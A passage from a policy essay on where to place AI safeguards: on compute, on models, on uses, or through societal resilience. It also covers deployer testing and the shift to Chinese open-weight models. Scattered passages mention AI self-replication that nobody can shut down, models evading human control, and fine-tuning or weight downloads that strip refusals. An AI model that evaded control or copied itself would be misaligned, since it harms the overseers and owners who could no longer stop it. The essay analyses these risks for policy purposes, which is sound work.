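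If the shop trains the model on rented chips, nobody else will see the result before customers use it. The shop can afford a basic check. Cao and colleagues took their harmful requests from public collections and had two language models grade the answers. The graders agreed 98.7% of the time on whether an answer complied. With 288 requests, a measured compliance rate of 10% has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, which is precise enough to detect a serious loss of refusals. The shop would also need a plan in case the model failed, such as adding a classifier or retraining the model.

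A refusal test does not cover the job an assistant is deployed to do. McDermid and colleagues describe a similar problem with electric motors for cars. A motor might drive one wheel or a whole axle, and analysing every possible arrangement is harder than analysing the one car being built. Likewise, a model's developer cannot check every product that others might build with it, but a shop that deploys the model as an assistant can check whether it gives correct advice about storing acid or reveals one customer's address to another. The shop would struggle to test for help with biological weapons because it lacks the necessary experts and money. It makes sense for the original developer to test for dangerous abilities, for whoever last changed the weights to test refusals, and for the deployer to test the finished product.

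This division fails if a company downloads a model that someone else has fine-tuned. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) points out that organisations may reuse such models without repeating the original safety training, and often with incomplete information about how the supplier made them. A site that distributes models could run a standard refusal test once and publish the result, which would take less work than having every user repeat it. Companies that changed the model again would need to retest it.

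McDermid and colleagues also note that in traditional safety engineering, checks become more independent as the potential harm increases. By that standard, the shop could test its own assistant, while a company that fine-tunes a model to advise on drug doses should have an outsider test it.

### Losing access

When a host changes its filters, a product may start refusing questions it answered the day before. Suppose a shop's assistant receives 200 questions about chemicals among its 2,000 questions a day. If a new filter wrongly blocks 5% of those 200, ten customers a day would get no answer. The host might not notice, because its average refusal rate across millions of users would barely change. The shop could detect the change by sending the assistant the same set of ordinary questions every morning, but it could not reverse it. Stricter filters cause the same problem for biologists on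 a larger scale.

Deployers can also lose access to a model completely. A company that had built its product on Anthropic's Fable 5 would have been without the model for 18 days in June 2026, through no fault of its own. A small deployer can reduce this risk by keeping a second provider ready, but it then has to test its assistant on two models.

The shop would depend even more on the host if it used a fine-tuning service. The host could reject its data, decline to offer fine-tuning on newer models, or retire the model that the shop had adapted. The shop would still have its 50,000 conversations and could repeat the training at little cost. Most of the expense would come from testing the new version and correcting whatever it did differently. Harmless-looking data can weaken a model's refusals, so a host that didn't test every fine-tuned model could prevent this only by restricting honest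 customers along with dishonest ones.

If the developer of an open-weight model filtered its training data, a pool shop using the model might lose knowledge instead of access. A filter for dangerous biology would hardly affect the shop. If a similar filter removed useful chemistry, the shop could put its product safety sheets in the prompt. A vaccine laboratory, however, might need knowledge that no short document can supply.

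Chip controls affect the shop only through the company that rents it the hardware. Richard Rudometkin, the sales executive whose company supplies Nvidia hardware in Malaysia, called the new US rules "another hurdle" and told Martin it was too early to say whether they would slow business. His company sells hardware, so his comments are only indirect evidence about small cloud firms.

Small cloud firms probably have a heavier burden relative to their size, because much of the compliance work is the same for any company. An extra compliance employee at $100,000 a year would cost 0.4% of revenue for a cloud firm earning $25 million, but only 0.004% for one earning $2.5 billion. If the smaller firm passed on the whole cost, the shop's annual bill of $35,000 would rise by $140. The shop would lose more if small cloud firms could not get chips or left the market, since it would have fewer companies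 to rent from.

### Whether restrictions move users elsewhere

If hosted models become too restrictive, companies may switch to open-weight ones, many of which are Chinese. American companies use them because they cost little, are easy to customise and perform nearly as well as leading American systems, according to the most detailed account, a report of 20 November 2026 by the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China.

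Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer service on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, built its flagship model on a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. The public learned of this only after an independent developer identified the Moonshot model.

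The report is weak evidence that safeguards drove these companies away from American models. It does not list refusals or account checks among the main reasons for switching. Airbnb and DoorDash paid the Chinese developers nothing, so price alone might explain much of the appeal. The chairmen, who want the government to support American open-weight models, also chose the three companies as illustrations. Bot Mutiny repeats the report's figure that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading site over the previous year, but downloads do not show how much people use a model or what they would have used instead.

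Restricting access to model weights does seem to matter, because companies need the weights to adapt a model freely and run it on their own servers, and the leading American developers mostly withhold theirs. According to the announcement of the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the committees examined whether American organisations have to choose between expensive or proprietary American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. In the ranking the committees used, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese models. But developers withhold weights for commercial reasons as well as for safety, so only part of the shift to Chinese models is due to safeguards.

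Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairmen also propose barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They want an "AI bill of materials" that would list the models inside a product. This list could help a buyer find out which safety tests apply to a model sold under another name. A small supplier that had to replace its Chinese model might find American open-weight alternatives less capable, or have to pay for a hosted service.

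DoorDash's answers to the committees show how much the difficulty of switching can vary. The company had deployed 25 Chinese model families at a cost of at least $5,000 each. It estimated that replacing one model within a larger system could take up to six months, but it could move most of its other uses almost immediately.

A better test of displacement would track what customers did after a host tightened a filter or suspended a model. The clearest known example of displacement is the research platform that Anthropic banned in 2026. When Claude refused a request, the platform could pass it to another company's model, so users could switch models without deciding to or even noticing.

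## The arguments over where to place controls

Each layer of safeguards puts work and expense on different people, so the dispute over where to place controls is partly about who should bear the burden. Curl and Rozenshtein argue in *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) that AI rules work better the more precisely policymakers identify the harm and the party best placed to prevent it. Much of the debate about who that party is took place in 2024, while California was considering SB 1047. Some people would put the main controls on computing power, some on models and some on harmful uses. Others would combine all of these and also make society less vulnerable.

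### Govern computing power

The case for controlling computing power starts with how much of it leading models need. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that the computing used to train the largest models had doubled about every six months since 2010, and that more computing had reliably produced more capable models. A developer that wants to build one of the best models therefore must obtain a great many chips.

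Sastry and colleagues then argue that chips are unusually easy to govern, for four reasons:

- Detectability: a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, and the building that houses it is hard to hide.
- Excludability: whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. Anyone can copy a published algorithm, by contrast, and the US government failed in the 1970s when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm.
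- Quantifiability: inspectors can count chips and look up how fast they are.
- Concentrated supply: one company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, with machines that only ASML produces.

They rate computing power against the other things a developer needs, and against the finished model. The ratings are judgements, not measurements.

| | Computing power | Data | Algorithms | Skilled people | Trained model |
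|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The argument also depends on rules about the use of AI not being enough by themselves. Sastry and colleagues expect such rules to fail against the most severe harms. A copy of a model runs on so little hardware that regulators cannot find every copy, and the people running it may be criminals or hostile states. The effects can also spread far beyond where the model is used, as they would if it helped someone design a new pathogen.

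Critics dispute the link between chips and a model's ability. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that developers increasingly improve models through better algorithms and design. It points to DeepSeek, which released a strong model far more cheaply than its American competitors despite export controls. Sastry and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that efficiency reduces the computing needed for a given ability, but that the most capable models will still need the most chips as long as larger training runs keep producing better models.

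That reply works better for competition between countries than for a harm that needs only a fixed level of ability. Suppose that training a model with a dangerous ability takes 10,000 H100s today, and that the number halves every year. In four years it would take 625, which is below the threshold of about 760 in the US remote-access rule. Regulators could still watch the largest developers, but by then many others could train a model with the same ability.

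Sastry and colleagues also compare computing power with uranium. The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reject such comparisons in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They argue that enriched uranium is very hard to do without, whereas rivals can match the best AI models within months. They think export controls can delay wide access to a dangerous ability by a few months at most. A government that wanted a longer delay would have to license model releases and restrict open weights. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that such powers would grow with each new technology. They recall that the US government once opened a criminal investigation of a programmer for releasing encryption software.

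Sastry and colleagues take seriously the risk that chip controls could threaten civil liberties, since monitoring could expose private or commercial information and anyone able to switch off other people's chips would gain great power. Their main answer is to exempt small-scale computing. They estimate that data-centre AI chips were less than 1% of the high-end chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. The exemption protects ordinary users only as long as dangerous training needs data-centre hardware. Sastry and colleagues say governments might have to rely more on other tools if developers learned to train powerful models on many linked gaming computers.

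Existing controls also apply to countries and companies rather than to particular harms. An export ban could stop a hospital's research in one country without affecting a fraudster in another. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge this drawback, and add that such bans can make researchers from some countries feel targeted. Permits built into chips could instead restrict particular kinds of work, but Sastry and colleagues call such mechanisms highly speculative.

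How far the argument applies to a harm depends on how much controllable hardware the harm requires. Fraud does not require much, replication requires at least a little for as long as it continues, and bioweapon uplift requires a large cluster only to train a leading general model. Specialised models can take far less computing to train. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10²³ operations, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. Sastry and colleagues accept that controls on computing cannot reliably reach models trained with so little.

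### Govern models

Supporters of rules for developers start with abilities that are dangerous in almost any setting. McDermid and colleagues give the examples of evading human control and explaining how to make bombs, and call work on such abilities "upstream" safety. "Downstream" safety concerns a system in the specific setting where people use it, such as a self-driving car on particular roads.

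The Carnegie Endowment (2025) estimates that five to ten American firms are building AI systems with the most advanced capabilities, each spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Rules for these firms could therefore address the danger at its source without affecting most of the industry.

The case for model safeguards rests mainly on the premise that one decision by a developer reaches every later user. A developer that finds before release that its model could help someone make a weapon can deal with the problem once, rather than leaving thousands of deployers to each find and fix it. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, described the bill in similar terms in his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), saying it would have developers of the largest models test whether those models could cause catastrophic harm and, if so, take reasonable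 steps to reduce the risk. Companies had already promised such tests, but Wiener thought the public should not have to rely on unenforceable promises. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who supported the bill, told TIME that companies racing for market share might not solve these problems on their own.

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li objected that no developer can predict every use of its model. Marcus replied in *Dear Fei-Fei* that her criticism did not fit his understanding of the bill and that she offered too little as an alternative. Wiener's description supports Marcus on the first point, because a developer can test for a few catastrophic abilities without predicting every other use. But passing those tests would not show that the model was safe, since users may later find ways to draw out abilities that the testers missed.

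In a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Representative Zoe Lofgren argued that if the law held developers liable for what others did with their models, they would stop releasing open models, which smaller companies depend on. Wiener answered that developers had to be able to shut down a model only while they still possessed it. His answer addressed Lofgren's concern about shutdown but not the one about liability.

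*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay on the website of the research group fast.ai, argues that nobody can make a general-purpose tool impossible to misuse, so a law that required safe models would leave the public with access only through a narrow service such as ChatGPT. SB 1047 required reasonable steps rather than a guarantee. But if people can cheaply remove the safeguards from downloaded weights, a cautious developer may conclude that the only reasonable step is to withhold the weights.

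The three harms differ in whether a developer can recognise the dangerous ability without knowing who will use it and why. A developer can often recognise it for biological weapons, at least when a novice would need specialised knowledge that few honest users ask for. It can also test whether a model can copy itself, and has its own reason to, since the model might do so inside the company before anyone else has access. Fraud mostly requires the ability to write well, which honest users also want. Wiener's letter reflects this difference. SB 1047 dealt with dangers such as new pathogens and massive cyberattacks, while most of the separate bills he listed on deepfakes and deceptive content put duties on the people who made or spread the material, or on online platforms.

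### Govern uses

In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, AI researcher Andrew Ng argues against SB 1047 by comparing a model to an electric motor. The same motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Ng argues that if the law made motor manufacturers liable for every harmful use, they would close down or make motors too weak to be useful. He thinks regulators should instead judge the application, such as the blender.

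Ng cites Narayanan and Kapoor, who set out the reasoning in AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property*. They start from the premise that whether an output is harmful depends on its context. In a phishing email, the malicious part is usually the attachment or the linked page, which the model has no access to. Similarly, propagandists can ask a model for an accurate summary of a true news story, then add the misleading context themselves.

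They infer from this that a model can reliably prevent misuse only by refusing whole categories of request. To be certain of never helping a bioterrorist, it would have to refuse to help with any bioengineering. They allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They first included sexual images of adults made without consent among these exceptions, but withdrew that after a reader pointed out that the model cannot know whether the person consented. They still think it is worthwhile for a model to refuse to generate any nude images, because honest users lose much less than they would if it refused to write emails.

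That correction makes the argument less absolute, because it now depends on how much honest use a blanket refusal would prevent, which varies by subject. Weapons-related biology falls between nude images and emails, since filters on it greatly hinder some researchers but don't affect most other people. Cullen O'Keefe, who also worked on the paper by Sastry and colleagues, takes a similar view in a direct reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024). He thinks some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful.

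The last premise is that someone closer to the harm has the missing context and can act on it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite email scanners and lists of malicious links, which work whether or not a model wrote the message. They would also require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor and report misuse. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, relies more on existing law. Its *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* suggests technical training for prosecutors and better information sharing between agencies.

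One objection to rules about use is that criminals do not obey them. Tech Policy Press' *How to Regulate Unsecured Open-Source AI* calls licence terms "meaningless" against sophisticated attackers such as hostile states. Supporters can reply that the rules should bind banks, email providers and DNA suppliers, which have to obey the law. This is a good answer when the offender needs such a supplier and cannot find one in a country without the rule. It is a weaker defence of a policy based on prosecution, because the police must find the offender.

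Prosecution also comes too late for some harms. Sastry and colleagues argue that prevention is justified when the damage would be so large that nobody could pay for it afterwards. Email filters and checks on DNA orders partly meet this objection because they work before the harm is complete.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that defences of this kind impose a great cost on the rest of society. They believe developers have a moral responsibility to bear some of it, since developers profit from the good uses, but they see no legal way to make them pay.

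Fraud fits the argument best, because a bank can often stop the payment or refund the victim. In a biological attack, a DNA supplier may be able to refuse the order, but if that fails, an epidemic cannot be undone. If a model copies itself onto other machines, there may be no human user to punish, and the owners of those machines, who are best placed to act, may not know it is there.

### Combine controls and strengthen society

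People who favour a combined approach begin with the premise that any control on an AI ability weakens as the ability spreads. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-3 as an example. The computing needed to train it in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of the price. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing than GPT-3. Some developers also release model weights without safeguards, as the French company Mistral has done with some of its models.

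Chatham House concludes that "any single point of control will be circumvented". It suggests two controls in addition to limits on the computing available for training. Hosts would restrict who can use a model, what they can ask and how often, and cloud companies would verify who uses the most advanced systems. An adversary would find it much harder to get around all three controls than one.

That holds only if the controls do not fail together, and none of the three stops someone who runs downloaded weights on their own hardware. Chatham House itself warns of gaps between countries' rules, and of dependence on American and Chinese cloud companies whose governments could abandon the controls. It recommends spreading infrastructure among like-minded states so that nobody controls every layer. This would reduce dependence on Washington, but more governments would have to agree on rules to avoid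 gaps.

Bernardi and colleagues add the premise that society can reduce the damage even after an ability has spread. They call this adaptation, a term they borrow from climate policy, where it means preparing for warming instead of preventing it. They divide it into three kinds of measure. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write phishing emails to an arms manufacturer's staff, hoping to sell its secrets to a foreign state:

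- Avoidance makes the attempt harder or less attractive. The company could make its employees' contact details harder to find.
- Defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed. The company could train its staff to spot phishing and let only a few people open sensitive files, with a colleague's approval.
- Remedy limits the damage after a success. The company could keep false documents among the real ones, so that the buyer cannot trust what it has bought.

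None of these measures depends on which model wrote the emails. But institutions may adapt too slowly. Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to act on the dangers of smoking, and that some harms from AI may be permanent. Kapoor and Narayanan admit in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the US government is poor at the ordinary policymaking this approach needs. They think this is one reason restrictions on AI companies look attractive, since the president can impose some of them alone. They reply that the government has to improve anyway, and that better computer security and DNA screening also help against threats that do not involve AI.

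The reply gives a good reason to start adapting, but it does not make adaptation any faster. Bernardi and colleagues recommend that developers release their most advanced models in stages to give society more time, so adaptation still depends partly on controls at the model layer.

The costs of separate safeguards also add up. Kapoor and Narayanan say that resilience, their term for society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, does not impose costs on AI companies. But someone has to pay for it, including the security testing they want for schools, hospitals and power grids, many of which now lack it. A small deployer might face these costs on top of account checks, filters and its own safety tests. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that resilience is the most neglected of the available defences and should become central. That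 is a reason to spend additional money on resilience before adding another filter, but it does not establish how much harm the spending would prevent.

Another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, on AI risk management, criticizes rules that assign duties one component at a time, because each party can do its part while nobody checks whether the harm has fallen. It compares this to the flooding of New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. The government responded to the broken levees with a $14.5 billion flood-control system, but weak public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the deaths.

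The essay recommends starting with a particular harm and mapping everything that contributes to it before assigning responsibilities. It also recommends involving outside experts so that companies do not judge their own work alone. This approach would make responsibility clearer, but governments would need a separate map for each harm, and a developer's or deployer's duties could differ between maps.

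Relying on adaptation also assumes that society can survive early failures and learn from them. That is reasonable for fraud, which consists of many separate losses, so banks can see which defences work and adjust them. It is much less safe for biological weapons, because a single successful attack could kill a great many people before anyone learned anything. For replication, the assumption may or may not hold. If copies spread slowly, owners might have time to secure their machines, but a population of copies that nobody can shut down would leave no chance to start again.
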